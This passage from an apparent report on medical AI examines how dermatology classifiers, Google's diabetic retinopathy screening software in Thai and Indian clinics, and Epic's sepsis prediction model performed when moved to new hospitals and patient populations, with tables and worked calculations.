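The AUCs for light and dark skin have wide, overlapping confidence intervals, but the difference in missed cancers is harder to attribute to chance. At its published threshold, ModelDerm caught 20 of 49 cancers on light skin and 6 of 48 on dark skin. DeepDerm caught 34 of 49 and 11 of 48. (General-purpose chatbots also miss many skin cancers: Andrei, Nodiți-Cuc and colleagues (2026), in *From ABCD to AI*, found that three of them each missed about half of 50 malignant lesions.)

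DeepDerm had the lowest AUC of the three models, 0.53, which is little better than guessing. Its training data included two sets of images from Stanford, the hospital that supplied the DDI images, so Daneshjou and colleagues infer that differences between sites are less likely to explain the failure. A buyer at Stanford who asked whether the development data included the hospital would have been told that they did. But the patients in those data were predominantly white, with mostly common cancers, so many of the people the hospital treats were left out. Premise 2, that the data match the site, has to hold for patients and diagnoses as well as for the institution.

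Skin tone and rare diseases do not explain the whole drop in performance. On light skin with common diseases only, the AUCs were still between 0.64 and 0.75, so 63% to 76% of each model's drop from its own test set to DDI remained. Some of that may come from the cameras and some from how lesions were selected. DDI contains only biopsied lesions, so even the benign ones had looked suspicious to a doctor. They are harder to tell from cancer than the moles most people have, and the preliminary version did not report how dermatologists did on the same photographs. The AUC of 0.53 is therefore probably too pessimistic for a clinic that photographs every mole. The comparison between light and dark skin is more reliable because both groups went through the same selection.

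Daneshjou and colleagues also tried three training methods meant to make a model work equally well across groups. None significantly narrowed the gap. The best of them raised DeepDerm's overall AUC from 0.53 to 0.57 but left it at 0.50 on dark skin. They concluded that the gap came from a lack of diverse training data. That may be right, but the methods need to know which group each image belongs to, and the training images had no skin-type labels, so the researchers used each image's source instead. If every source contained mostly light skin, the methods had nothing useful to balance. According to *Dermoscopy at an Inflection Point*, further training on suitable images reduced the gap in Daneshjou's later work.

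Classifiers may need more images of darker skin than of lighter skin to perform equally well. *Performance of Artificial Intelligence Imaging Models in Detecting Dermatological Manifestations* compares one model for Fitzpatrick types 1 to 3 with another for types 4 and 5, each given the same number of images. The model for lighter skin did better. The paper suggests that diseases may vary more in appearance on darker skin or stand out less from the skin around them. Its samples were small, so it supports collecting more images of dark skin but doesn't establish how many more are needed.

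Tjiu and Lu pooled six studies that reported results by skin tone and found an AUC of 0.89 for skin types I to III and 0.82 for types IV to VI, a gap of 0.07. Their table lists one of the six, Daneshjou's, with 1,850 images and an AUC of 0.90, but the published dataset has 656 images, and none of the AUCs in the preliminary version was above 0.75. An error that large in one of six studies is a good reason not to rely on the 0.07, although most of the DDI results show a gap in the same direction.

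### A different mix of conditions

Rikhye and colleagues dispute that skin tone is the main cause of errors after a model moves to a new site. Their model had scored 82.6% on in-house cases, about nine points more than on photographs taken by clinicians at Stanford and twelve more than on those taken by patients. In a regression, errors were associated with the category of condition and with disagreement among the panel of dermatologists, but not with age, sex or skin type. Infections such as shingles and ringworm were more common at Stanford, while the in-house data contained more moles, acne, eczema and psoriasis.

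They then drew 500 cases from each Stanford group so that the mix of conditions matched the in-house data, and also did the reverse.

| Cases | Mix of conditions | Top-3 accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| In-house | In-house | 82.6% |
| Stanford, clinicians' photographs | Stanford | 73.6% |
| Stanford, patients' photographs | Stanford | 70.7% |
| Stanford, clinicians' photographs | In-house | 83.6% |
| Stanford, patients' photographs | In-house | 79.1% |
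| In-house | Stanford | 78.9% |

Rikhye and colleagues emphasise that with the in-house mix, the gap for clinicians' photographs disappears and the gap for patients' photographs shrinks from 11.9 points to 3.5. The last row is less favourable to their explanation, because giving the in-house cases Stanford's mix lowered accuracy by only 3.7 points, about two-fifths of the gap for clinicians' photographs and less than a third of the gap for patients'.

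Both calculations can be correct. Suppose a model correctly classifies 90% of common conditions at both sites, but only 60% of uncommon ones in-house and 40% at a new clinic. Uncommon conditions make up 20% of the in-house cases and 50% of the clinic's. Overall accuracy is then 84% in-house and 65% at the clinic, a gap of 19 points. Reweighting the clinic's cases to the in-house mix raises its accuracy to 80%, which closes 15 points of the gap. Reweighting the in-house cases to the clinic's mix lowers in-house accuracy to 75%, which closes only 9 points. The results differ because the model does worse on uncommon conditions at the clinic, and the in-house mix gives those cases less weight.

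Something similar may have happened at Stanford. The changed mix of conditions explains a good part of the loss, but the model also seems to have done worse at Stanford than in-house on some of the conditions common at Stanford. The researchers matched broad categories, so a category such as "infections" may have contained different diseases in the two places. A hospital that reweighted the in-house score to its own mix, as in the earlier arithmetic on covariate shift, would have expected 78.9% and got 73.6% or less.

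The evidence that skin type did not matter is much weaker. Only 63 patients had a recorded skin type of V or VI, and the type was unknown for more than 500. The 2024 preprint *Closing the AI generalization gap by adjusting for dermatology condition distribution differences* reports that accuracy on clinicians' photographs was 66.8% for types I and II and 62.3% for types V and VI, with a 95% confidence interval of 49% to 74% for the darker group. Those data are compatible with a 15-point gap or with no gap. Google funded the study and its employees took part in the analysis, so an independent replication would be useful.

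The strongest evidence that conditions matter comes from attempts to fix the model. The researchers set aside 80% of the Stanford cases for testing and used some or all of the rest to adjust the model.

| Adjustment | Clinicians' photographs | Patients' photographs |
|---|---|---|
| None | 72.6% | 69.7% |
| Recalibrate the scores | 76.8% | 77.8% |
| Retrain on in-house cases with Stanford's mix | 78.1% | 78.4% |
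| Retrain with Stanford cases chosen at random | 74.2% | 77.1% |
| Retrain with Stanford cases, favouring unfamiliar conditions | 83.7% | 80.2% |
| Retrain only the last layer on those cases, then recalibrate | 85.9% | 84.2% |

Adding random Stanford cases improved performance on clinicians' photographs by less than two points. Adding cases of conditions that were scarce in the in-house data improved it by eleven points, although both sets came from the same clinics and cameras. If unfamiliar cameras had been the main problem, the random cases should have helped nearly as much. Retraining only the last layer was enough, which suggests the rest of the network already extracted useful features from the new images.

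Rikhye and colleagues fitted their recalibration to a labelled 20% of the Stanford cases, although they describe it as needing only the expected mix of conditions. A clinic that copied the method would first need dermatologists to label several hundred local cases.

Results for cancer classifiers also vary with the kind of lesion. According to *Dermoscopy at an Inflection Point*, the best algorithm in a 2019 international challenge had a balanced accuracy of 82.0% on familiar data and 58.8% on a dataset designed to reflect clinical variety. Balanced accuracy averages the accuracy for each class, so common classes do not dominate. Diagnoses absent from the training data were especially difficult. *Artificial Intelligence in Dermatology Image Analysis* describes another test by Winkler's team, in which a commercial classifier did well on most sets of melanomas but poorly on those under nails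 and on mucous membranes, such as the lining of the mouth.

### Cancer models on unfamiliar diseases

Kunwor and colleagues tried to measure the effects of disease and skin tone with public data. Of their four networks, one was a cancer classifier trained on HAM10000 and a similar archive, two (DermLIP and MONET) were trained on dermatology images and text, and DINOv3 was trained on everyday pictures. They froze each network and fitted a small new classifier to its embeddings for each dataset. For disease, they compared eight kinds of lesion in the cancer archives with seven categories of condition in SCIN, a collection dominated by rashes, infections and other non-cancerous problems. For skin tone, they measured the gap between the best and worst of three skin-tone groups in DDI, where the task was to separate benign from malignant lesions.

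The first three columns of numbers below show their balanced accuracies. The last two show accuracies rescaled so that 0 is guessing and 1 is perfect, a calculation that is not in the study.

| Model | Cancer archives | SCIN | Tone gap on DDI | Fall to SCIN, rescaled | Tone gap, rescaled |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cancer classifier | 0.62 | 0.21 | 0.14 | 0.49 | 0.28 |
| DermLIP | 0.52 | 0.36 | 0.14 | 0.20 | 0.28 |
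| MONET | 0.52 | 0.34 | 0.10 | 0.22 | 0.20 |
| DINOv3 | 0.47 | 0.31 | 0.18 | 0.20 | 0.36 |

Kunwor and colleagues conclude that disease matters more than skin tone for every model. The first three columns support this for three of the four models, but DINOv3 fell by 0.16 on SCIN, slightly less than its skin-tone gap of 0.18. The comparison also favours their conclusion, because guessing scores 0.50 on DDI, where there are two possible answers, and about 0.14 on a task with seven, so a difference of the same size means more on DDI. After rescaling to account for chance, the fall from unfamiliar diseases is still larger than the skin-tone gap for the cancer classifier, but about equal for MONET and smaller for the other two models. Kunwor and colleagues acknowledge that they did not correct the accuracy comparison for chance.

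The tone gaps may also be mostly noise. Each skin-tone group had between 55 and 77 test images. If about 22% were malignant, as in the preliminary version of DDI, each group had about 15 cancers. A model that was right 60% of the time in every group would show an average gap of about 0.12 between its best and worst groups by chance. The reported gaps run from 0.10 to 0.18, and the cancer classifier did worst on the lightest skin while DINOv3 did worst on the darkest. But these results can't show that the effect of tone is small, because they could easily hide a real gap of 0.10.

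The 0.21 comes from a new classifier fitted to SCIN's own labels, so it measures how much of the cancer network can be reused for other diseases. The fall from 0.62 therefore does not show what happens when a clinic installs a cancer classifier unchanged, since that model would have no output for eczema. The camera probably changed as well, because the cancer archives are largely dermoscopic and SCIN consists of ordinary photographs.

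One measurement by Kunwor and colleagues avoids some of these problems. For each image, they found the ten most similar images according to the network, counted how many had the same label, and subtracted the number expected by chance. The cancer classifier's excess was 42 percentage points on its home data but only 6 on SCIN, where DermLIP's was 23. Training narrowly on cancer seems to leave a network with few features that distinguish rashes from one another. For DermLIP and MONET, ten labelled examples of each category were enough to match or beat a classifier fitted to all the training data. This agrees with Rikhye's result that a modest number of well-chosen cases can adapt a model. However, Kunwor and colleagues tested the approach only on SCIN and call it a potential recipe rather than a validated one.

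### Separating tone, condition and camera

The studies got different results partly because they tested models on different tasks. The accuracy of a model that must choose among 419 conditions is bound to depend on which conditions patients have. When a model only separates benign from malignant lesions, it benefits less from a change in the mix of rashes and may be more affected by how a cancer looks on dark skin. Results on one task are therefore not conclusive for the other.

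A study designed to separate the effects of skin tone and camera would test one model on one task, with enough patients in every combination of skin tone and condition. Researchers would photograph each patient with every type of camera, as Winkler and colleagues photographed each lesion with and without ink, and compare pictures of the same lesion to measure the camera's effect. All the labels would come from biopsies or a single panel of dermatologists. The researchers would also need to measure how well dermatologists did on each combination, because a lower model score might reflect cases that are harder for everyone.

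Such a study would need about 290 cancers in each of two skin-tone groups to have an 80% chance of detecting a drop in sensitivity from 80% to 70% between them. The preliminary DDI had 49 cancers in one group and 48 in the other. At the same share of malignant lesions, each group would need about 1,300 images, and more if the images were also divided by condition.

Experiments on the training data can also help developers decide what to collect. *Generative models improve fairness of medical classifiers under distribution shifts* describes dermatology datasets that differ in conditions, demographics and cameras all at once. To separate these effects, the researchers deliberately skewed the training data by sex, skin tone or age. If a model's accuracy on dark skin falls when they remove only images of dark skin, the cause is much clearer than in a comparison between two hospitals. The method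 requires a dataset with enough images of dark skin to begin with.

Even a perfect study design could not fully separate the effects of skin tone and disease, because the two are related in life. Acral lentiginous melanoma, which occurs on the palms, soles and under the nails, disproportionately affects people with darker skin (Ivanovic, Popa and colleagues, 2026, *The Evolving Role of Artificial Intelligence in Dermatology*). A comparison matched on diagnosis, like DDI, removes that difference to isolate the effect of tone, but a patient with dark skin faces both effects. A clinic therefore needs the overall miss rate among its own dark-skinned patients, while a developer needs the separate effects to know whether to collect more images of dark skin or of acral melanoma.

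The existing literature is unlikely to contain enough of the missing cases. Of the 30 studies that Ivanovic and colleagues reviewed, 14 came from Europe and 60% concerned melanoma and related lesions. They found few studies from poorer countries, with India the only exception. Their pooled AUC of 0.92 comes mostly from controlled tests, and they found only three randomised trials. In one of them, AI assistance raised the diagnostic accuracy of non-specialists from 43.8% to 53.9%. Such results are encouraging for clinics like the trial's, but a clinic with different patients can't use them to estimate how many cancers the model would miss.

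## Retinal screening software in Thai clinics

Diabetic retinopathy is damage that diabetes does to the small blood vessels of the retina. It can cause blindness, but early treatment often prevents this, so health services photograph the retinas of people with diabetes to look for signs of damage. Google developed a model to read these photographs, and researchers have tested it on archived images and in clinics in Thailand and India. The main problem in the Thai clinics was that the model often gave no answer, whereas the X-ray and skin models gave wrong answers at new sites. Patients who got no answer then had to travel to a specialist.

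### Accuracy on archived photographs

Gulshan and colleagues at Google published the first results in 2016. They trained a network on more than 128,000 retinal photographs graded by ophthalmologists, according to *A Roadmap for National Diabetic Retinopathy Screening in Croatia*. The network was designed to detect referable retinopathy, which is disease rated moderate or worse on a standard five-point scale. *Translational Applications of Retinal Biomarkers* reports AUCs of 0.991 on one test set and 0.990 on another. At a threshold chosen to miss few cases, the network's sensitivity was 96% to 98% and its specificity 93% to 94%.

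Thailand had good reasons to want retinal screening software. *Deep learning versus human graders for classifying diabetic retinopathy severity* (Ruamviboonsuk, Krause and colleagues, 2019) reports 1,500 ophthalmologists for about 4.5 million people with diabetes. Half of them work in Bangkok, while most of the patients live at least 100 kilometres from the provincial hospitals where ophthalmologists usually practise. The national screening programme began in 2013 with a target of screening 60% of diabetic patients, but it had screened fewer than 50% every year.

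Ruamviboonsuk and colleagues tested a later version of the model on the programme's own archive. They drew 7,517 patients at random from the national diabetes registry, in proportion to the number of diabetic patients in each of the 13 health regions, and the photographs came from cameras by six manufacturers. The sample met premise 2, that the test data match the site, about as well as could be expected. The model had a sensitivity of 96.8% and a specificity of 95.6%, compared with 73.4% and 98.0% for the nurses, technicians and ophthalmologists who normally graded photographs for the programme.

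These figures are too favourable because the researchers assumed that a grade was correct whenever the model and the human grader agreed on it, so mistakes that both made counted as successes. To measure the effect, they sent a sample of these photographs to retina specialists and extrapolated from the result. Estimated sensitivity fell to 86.2% for the model and 61.1% for the human graders, and the model's estimated share of missed cases rose from about 3% to 14%.

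The researchers also excluded the 4,595 of 29,943 images (15%) that either the model or the grader considered ungradable, meaning too poor to assess. Ruamviboonsuk and colleagues acknowledged that this might have inflated the model's performance, and they wanted the problem addressed before anyone deployed the model. They had allowed for 20% of photographs being unusable when they calculated how many patients they needed. A study can make up for an unusable photograph by enrolling another patient, but a clinic still has to care for the patient whose photograph was unusable.

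### Photography in eleven clinics

Beede, Baylor and colleagues (2020), in *A Human-Centered Evaluation of a Deep Learning System Deployed in Clinics*, studied what happened when nurses used the model. Over eight months, the Google researchers visited 11 clinics in the provinces of Pathum Thani and Chiang Mai, where they interviewed nurses and watched them screen patients.

Before the software arrived, nurses photographed patients' eyes and made a first assessment. One told the researchers, "I know if it's not normal, but I don't know what to call it." Nurses typically emailed normal-looking images to an ophthalmologist in batches covering several weeks, and got the results one to two weeks later. The whole process could take up to ten weeks, while the software could in principle give a result in less than ten minutes (*Google’s medical AI was super accurate in a lab*, MIT Technology Review,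 2020).

The software rejected any photograph whose quality fell below a set threshold. MIT Technology Review reports that it rejected more than a fifth of the photographs. Nurses were photographing dozens of patients an hour, often in poor light. Retinal Physician's *AI screening for diabetic retinopathy* gives a second-hand range of 8% to 39% for rejection rates in Thailand. If that range describes different clinics, the highest rate was nearly five times the lowest.

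Patients with rejected photographs had to see a specialist at another clinic on another day, which was hard for anyone who had no car or could not take time off work. Nurses sometimes wasted time retaking or editing the images. They were especially frustrated when a rejected image looked healthy to them, though their judgment was not always better than the software's. In the archive study, retina specialists reviewed a sample of photographs on which the model and a regional grader disagreed about whether the image could be graded, and sided with the model 71% of the time.

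The software ran on remote servers, so slow internet connections caused delays too. One nurse said patients had been waiting since 6 a.m. and the clinic could screen only ten people in the first two hours. Some nurses discouraged patients from joining the study because a referral could take time and money, according to NZ Optics' *Adding a human perspective to AI*. The software's performance data may therefore be missing the patients for whom a hospital trip was hardest.

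The archive study represented Thailand's patients well, and even its cameras, but not the clinics' lighting, pace of work or internet connections. The researchers counted the spoiled photographs in the archive, then excluded them and measured the model's accuracy only on photographs that both it and a human grader accepted. Premise 2 therefore held for patients but failed for photographs. Premise 4, that the task is the same, also failed, because the study dropped ungradable images from the analysis, while clinics referred patients with such images to a specialist.

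### How rejections change the results for patients

Suppose a clinic screens 1,000 patients, of whom 100 have referable disease. The software rejects the photographs of one patient in five, regardless of whether they have the disease. For the other patients, it has a sensitivity of 97% and a specificity of 96%, close to the published figures for Thailand.

| | Has the disease | Does not have it | Total |
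|---|---|---|---|
| Photograph rejected | 20 | 180 | 200 |
| Graded and flagged | 78 | 29 | 107 |
| Graded and cleared | 2 | 691 | 693 |
| Total | 100 | 900 | 1,000 |

If the clinic refers everyone whose photograph is rejected or flagged, 307 patients have to travel, and 98 of them have the disease. If the software could grade every photograph equally well, the clinic would refer 133 patients, and 97 of them would have the disease. The rejections more than double the number of journeys but find only one more patient with the disease. Only 691 of the 900 healthy patients go home without a referral, so the specificity in practice is 77%, although a study that included only gradable photographs would report 96%.

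The danger to patients' sight depends on whether those with rejected photographs make the journey. If none did, the clinic would find 78 of the 100 sick patients instead of 98, and the model's published sensitivity would still be 97%. Regulators were unlikely to notice, because Google's system already had a CE mark, the European approval, which covered Thailand. According to MIT Technology Review, approval rules in Europe and the United States also concentrated on accuracy.

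### What the developers changed

At first, the study protocol automatically referred every patient with an ungradable image to an ophthalmologist. After the clinic visits, the researchers changed the protocol so that eye specialists reviewed the image alongside the patient's medical records and decided whether a referral was necessary. Beede (2020) writes in *Healthcare AI systems that put people at the center* that this reduced unnecessary travel, missed work and anxiety, but gives no figures. The team also began designing new ways of working with local staff, such as training nurses to use their own judgment in borderline cases.

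This change could prevent many of the 180 unnecessary journeys in the example above without retraining the model. It requires specialists' time, which the software was supposed to save, but specialists can review the images remotely.

In 2023, after the system had screened more than 200,000 people, Widner and colleagues at Google described the deployments. *The Evolving Regulatory Paradigm of AI in MedTech* summarises the five challenges they identified. One was that the quality of data and labels matters as much as the quantity. Another was that a model's performance on stored data may not match its performance in use, so developers need both retrospective and prospective tests. The team also needed specialists in user experience, regulation and ethics as well as software engineers.

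### The prospective study

*Real-time diabetic retinopathy screening by deep learning* (Ruamviboonsuk, Nganthavee and colleagues, 2022) reports a prospective study at nine primary care sites in Thailand's national programme between December 2018 and March 2020. The researchers enrolled patients first and recorded results as they came in, so they could not choose only the convenient photographs from an archive. Beede's team apparently worked alongside this study.

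The researchers considered 7,940 patients from the national registry and analysed 7,651. They excluded people with known advanced retinopathy, previous retinal treatment or another eye disease that needed a referral, and anyone whose eyes could not be photographed. The software gave its reading and a recommendation while the patient was still at the clinic. As a safeguard, a regional retina specialist also read every image. A separate panel of three American retina specialists decided the correct readings.

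The outcome was vision-threatening retinopathy, which includes severe disease and swelling of the macula, the centre of the retina. Sensitivity was 91.4% (95% confidence interval 87.1% to 95.0%) for the software and 84.8% for the regional specialists. The software's specificity was 95.4%, and the specialists' was almost the same. About four in five of the patients the software flagged had the disease. Staff referred 2,412 patients (31.5%) for retinopathy, macular swelling, ungradable images or poor eyesight, so the referral rate does not measure how common the disease was.

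The study is strong evidence that the model's accuracy carried over to Thai clinics, but specialists were checking every image. In *Artificial intelligence deployment in diabetic retinopathy* (2022), a commentary published with the study, Yuan and Lee note that the programme's usual graders are not retina specialists, so results might differ if they did the checking. They also consider some supposed advantages unproven, including the idea that patients are more likely to see a specialist if they get their result on the spot. Even if that is true, a specialist may not be available. Slow connections and camera problems still had no validated solutions.

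### More than 600,000 patients in India

The model's largest published use has been in the Indian state of Tamil Nadu, where Aravind Eye Hospitals has screened more than 600,000 people with it under the name Automated Retinal Disease Assessment. Brant, Singh and colleagues (2025), in *Performance of a Deep Learning Diabetic Retinopathy Algorithm in India*, checked its performance at 45 sites from January 2019 to July 2023. About once a quarter, they drew around 400 photographs at random from all uses of the software, and three American ophthalmologists graded each one. The final sample was 4,537 photographs, each from a different patient.

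The move to India was easier than the move to Thailand in one respect, because Indian hospitals had supplied some of the training images. Staff in India also took up to three photographs of each eye, and if none was gradable, they widened the patient's pupils with drops and tried again. *Evaluating a Deep Learning Diabetic Retinopathy Grading System* cites a fall of about 20% in the proportion of gradable images when screeners use handheld cameras without widening the pupils.

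Brant and colleagues list earlier results for the same system, and three of the tests used the same outcome, sight-threatening disease.

| Test | Sensitivity | Specificity |
|---|---|---|
| Archived Thai photographs (2020) | 95.0% | 98.0% |
| Thai clinics, prospective (2022) | 91.4% | 95.4% |
| Indian sites in routine use (2025) | 95.9% | 94.9% |

Sensitivity shows no clear trend, since the Thai clinics' confidence interval reaches 95.0%. Specificity was lower in live use, where the software wrongly flagged 4.6% to 5.1% of healthy patients instead of 2.0%. The comparison is rough because the patients and the methods of deciding the correct diagnosis differed, but the drops in performance are much smaller than those of the chest X-ray and skin models.

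Brant and colleagues report a "clinically important miss rate" of 0% for severe and proliferative retinopathy, the most dangerous stages. The software graded four such cases as moderate, but patients with moderate disease or an ungradable photograph are also referred. The sample contained 146 patients at these stages, so a true miss rate of 2% would still produce no misses about one time in twenty. The miss rate for all sight-threatening disease was 3.7%, and the missed patients had macular swelling. The researchers estimate that the software has led to referrals for at least 22,200 people with severe or proliferative disease. By the same extrapolation, it would have missed about 2,200 people with macular swelling, although an ophthalmologist also reviewed the case at many sites.

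Several of the researchers work for Google or its sister company, Verily. The researchers kept only photographs on which all three graders reached a consensus, which probably removed some of the hardest images and made the accuracy look better than it was. But to their knowledge, they were the first to publish such figures on this scale for any approved eye-screening AI.

After more than four years of use, the software still rejected 20.9% of photographs, about the same share as in the Thai clinics. The ophthalmologists considered only 13.1% ungradable, so at least 351 of the 947 rejected photographs, or 37%, were good enough for a human expert to grade. The software rejected 32.5% of photographs from people over 60 and 14.9% from younger people, possibly because older eyes are cloudier and their pupils widen less. If those rates held elsewhere, a clinic where 70% of patients were over 60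 would have about 27% of its photographs rejected.

The Indian sites referred any patient with at least one ungradable eye. If each eye's photograph were rejected independently, a 20.9% rejection rate would mean referring 37% of patients for that reason alone. The true share is probably lower, because a person's two eyes tend to be alike and a repeat photograph may succeed. Brant and colleagues explain that the developers set a strict quality filter to protect diagnostic accuracy, and that each institution could in principle change it. A looser filter would spare some patients a journey, but the published sensitivity would no longer apply, because it comes only from gradable photographs. The hospital would have to measure the model's accuracy on the poorer images it had started to accept.

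## A sepsis warning model used across many hospitals

A hospital record lists the tests staff have ordered and the drugs they have given, so it reflects what they think about a patient's condition as well as the condition itself. A model that reads such records can pick up the doctors' suspicions along with signs of disease. This happened with the Epic Sepsis Model. In *Performance of a Sepsis Prediction Model Across Different Sepsis Definitions*, Dutta, McMurry and colleagues (2026) call it perhaps the most widely implemented machine-learning model in health care.

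Sepsis is a life-threatening reaction to infection in which organs begin to fail. One in three patients who die in an American hospital has sepsis, according to government figures in the University of Michigan's *Popular sepsis prediction tool less accurate than claimed*. Early treatment saves lives, but doctors often can't tell at first whether a patient has sepsis, so hospitals want a warning before the condition becomes obvious.

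### One formula in hundreds of hospitals

In 2021, 56% of American hospitals and health systems used electronic record software from Epic Systems. The company's first sepsis model was a logistic regression, a formula that multiplies each input by a fixed weight, adds the results and converts the sum into a risk score. The inputs included age, existing illnesses, vital signs, laboratory results, medicines and procedures. The software recalculated the score, from 0 to 100, every 15 or 20 minutes, and Epic suggested setting the threshold for alerting staff between 5 and 8.

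Epic built the model from 405,000 patient encounters at three health care organisations. The model came with Epic's record system, so hospitals already using that system did not have to collect training data or fit their own model. By 2021, 170 customers representing hundreds of hospitals were using it. Wong, Currey and colleagues (2026) note in *Multicenter Prospective Validation of an Updated Proprietary Sepsis Prediction Model* that hospitals commonly adopt sepsis tools without first testing them on their own patients.

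### The Michigan test and Epic's reply

In 2021, Karandeep Singh and colleagues at the University of Michigan published what they described as the first independent test of the model. It covered about 38,500 stays at the university's hospitals between December 2018 and October 2019, 2,552 of which (7%) involved sepsis. The model's AUC was 0.63, compared with 0.76 to 0.83 in Epic's own documents, according to Fierce Healthcare's *Epic's widely used sepsis prediction model falls short among Michigan Medicine patients*.

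At an alert threshold of 6, the model flagged 18% of all patients and missed 67% of the sepsis cases. Only 12% of the flagged patients had sepsis, so staff would have to check about eight patients to find one case.

Epic replied that the researchers had left out the tuning every hospital has to do before using the model. It argued that a threshold of 6 would suit a rapid response team that wants to check many patients, while doctors and nurses on the wards would need a higher one. Epic also rejected the charge of secrecy, saying that customers can see the full formula. It pointed out that the model would probably have identified 183 patients whom staff might otherwise have missed, as Jercich reports in *Research suggests Epic Sepsis Model is lacking in predictive power*.

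The threshold can't explain the low AUC, which does not depend on any threshold. A higher one would have reduced the false alarms, but the model would then have missed even more than two-thirds of the cases. The researchers' choice was also within Epic's suggested range, and the hospital's own committee had picked it. The 183 patients are a real benefit, but the model produced alerts for about 7,000 patients, or 38 for each of the 183. (Some press reports say that the model caught 7% of the cases clinicians missed. In fact 183 is 7% of all 2,552 sepsis patients, so it must have caught a larger share of the missed ones.)

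Singh accepted that Epic's analysis was not wrong. In his view, the two sides had measured different things.

### Two definitions of sepsis

Epic's developers counted a patient as having sepsis if the hospital had billed for it, and dated its onset to when a clinician intervened, for example by ordering antibiotics. Singh's team used a definition closer to those of Medicare, the federal insurance programme, and the Centers for Disease Control and Prevention (CDC). A patient whose sepsis nobody recognised could therefore count as a sepsis case in Michigan's data but not in Epic's. Billing practices also differ between hospitals and between departments of the same hospital. So premise 4, that the task is the same, failed regardless of any differences between the patients.

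Dutta and colleagues evaluated a later version of the model at Mass General Brigham, a group of nine hospitals in the northeastern United States, using three definitions of sepsis on the same 198,494 encounters. Sepsis-3 is an international consensus definition common in research, SEP-1 is the basis of Medicare's quality reporting, and the CDC designed the Adult Sepsis Event to track sepsis across the country.

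| Definition | Patients with sepsis | AUC |
|---|---|---|
| Sepsis-3 | 5,832 | 0.89 |
| SEP-1 | 2,366 | 0.94 |
| Adult Sepsis Event | 3,881 | 0.85 |

All three rows use the same patients and model scores, so the 0.09 difference between the highest and lowest AUC comes entirely from the labels and onset times that each definition sets. Michigan's result was 0.13 below the bottom of Epic's range. The change of definition could plausibly account for much of that gap, although the comparison is indirect because the two versions of the model are very different.

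To notice this problem, a hospital would have to apply the developer's labelling rule to some of its own records and compare the result with its doctors' judgment.

### Inputs that record what doctors already suspect

Suppose a doctor suspects an infection at 10:00 and orders antibiotics. The model has antibiotics among its inputs, so it raises the patient's score at 10:15. At 11:00, the patient's test results meet the formal criteria for sepsis. A study that counts every score before 11:00 would credit the model with a warning 45 minutes early, even though the doctor was already treating the patient.

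Kamran, Tjandra and colleagues (2024), in *Evaluation of Sepsis Prediction Models before Onset of Treatment*, tested how much of the model's performance came from such cases. They used 77,582 Michigan hospital stays, 3,766 of them with sepsis. In 85% of the sepsis cases, staff had ordered antibiotics, fluids, a blood culture or a lactate test (often used when doctors suspect sepsis) before the patient met the sepsis criteria. The researchers gave each patient the highest score the model had produced up to a cut-off time, then repeated this with earlier and earlier cut-offs.

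| Scores counted | AUC | Sepsis cases flagged | Flagged patients who had sepsis |
|---|---|---|---|
| Whole hospital stay | 0.87 | 79% | 16% |
| Until the patient met the sepsis criteria | 0.62 | 38% | 8% |
| Until then or the first order suggesting sepsis, whichever came first | 0.47 | 20% | 5% |

The AUC fell from 0.87 to 0.47 without any change of hospital. Some of the fall is unrelated to doctors' orders, because less information is available early in a stay. To account for this, Kamran and colleagues built a simple model that used only vital signs, nursing scores, demographics and past visits. Its AUC fell from 0.60 to 0.51 between the second and third cut-offs, while the Epic model's fell from 0.62 to 0.47. The 0.06 difference between these drops is a rough estimate of how much inputs that reflect doctors' decisions contributed to the Epic model's AUC.

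The figure of 0.47 may also slightly understate the model's performance. Half of the sepsis patients met the criteria within five hours of admission, while the typical patient without sepsis stayed for 86 hours. Patients who stay longer without receiving such an order have more chances to reach a high score, even if the model is no less accurate for them at any given moment.

These results also complicate Singh's explanation. If Epic had counted only the scores before a clinician intervened, its test should have been harder than Michigan's. The timing of onset helps explain Epic's higher figures only if the inputs still included traces of treatment, such as an earlier dose of antibiotics. Otherwise, the difference must have come from the billing codes or the patients.

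Testing at another hospital would not necessarily expose a dependence on treatment, because doctors everywhere order antibiotics when they suspect an infection. Chest drains in X-rays of collapsed lungs cause the same difficulty, since they are also a treatment. But hospitals differ in how early they treat. Where most patients with a fever get antibiotics, an order is weaker evidence of sepsis, and a model with a fixed weight for antibiotics would raise more false alarms. Where doctors treat late, the score would rise late. In *External validation of the Epic sepsis predictive model in 2 county emergency departments*, Ostermayer, Braunheim and colleagues (2024) found that the model caught 14.7% of cases at the two Texas departments, with a median warning time of zero minutes.

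### Different patients under one definition

*Patient Versus Prediction-Level Evaluation of a Dynamic Clinical Prediction Model of Sepsis* reports that the original model's AUC ranged from 0.47 to 0.83 in outside studies. This range is a poor measure of how much hospitals differ, because the 0.47 is Kamran's figure for scores before treatment, and Dutta and colleagues trace the 0.83 to a study that identified sepsis from diagnostic codes.

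In *Factors Associated With Variability in the Performance of a Proprietary Sepsis Prediction Model*, Lyons, Hofford and colleagues (2023) compared the model's performance at nine hospitals in one network. The model did worse where sepsis was more common and where more patients had cancer or several illnesses at once, according to Malcom's *Epic sepsis model’s ability to predict depends on hospital factors*.

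The AUC is likely lower at these hospitals because their patients without sepsis are sicker too. A higher rate of sepsis alone, which is label shift, should not lower it. Someone recovering from cancer treatment may have a fast heartbeat and abnormal blood results without having sepsis, and so is harder to distinguish from a sepsis patient than a healthy visitor to the emergency department is. The same effect appears inside Mass General Brigham, where Dutta and colleagues found that the later version's AUC for predicting sepsis in the next eight hours was 0.90 in the emergency department, 0.82 on the wards and 0.76 in intensive care.

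Wong and colleagues ran the original model at four health systems, using the same definition of sepsis and the same timing rules, and its AUC ranged from 0.65 to 0.84. Differences in definition can't explain that spread, so some of the drop in performance at Michigan probably came from its patients or from how its staff treat and record them. No study has measured exactly how much each cause contributed to the gap between Michigan's 0.63 and Epic's figures.

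### A version that each hospital trains for itself

Epic released a second version in 2022. It replaced the single formula with a large set of decision trees, each fitted to correct the errors of those before it. It also replaced billing codes with the Sepsis-3 definition. Epic told Becker's Hospital Review, in *Epic overhauls sepsis algorithm*, that Sepsis-3 had not existed when it built the first model. Hospitals could also train the new version on their own records.

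At Mass General Brigham, Epic supplied the model's design, list of inputs and training settings. The hospitals matched each input to the corresponding item in their own records and trained the model on about 250,000 encounters from early 2023. They then ran it from March to August 2024, storing its scores without showing them to staff, and got the 0.89 reported above for Sepsis-3.

Wong and colleagues tested the second version on 227,091 encounters at four health systems, each of which had tuned it to local data before switching it on. For each system, they found the cutoff score that would have identified 60% of the sepsis cases in the test. The last row of the table is calculated from their figures.

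| | Michigan | Oregon | Emory | MetroHealth |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AUC | 0.82 | 0.85 | 0.90 | 0.92 |
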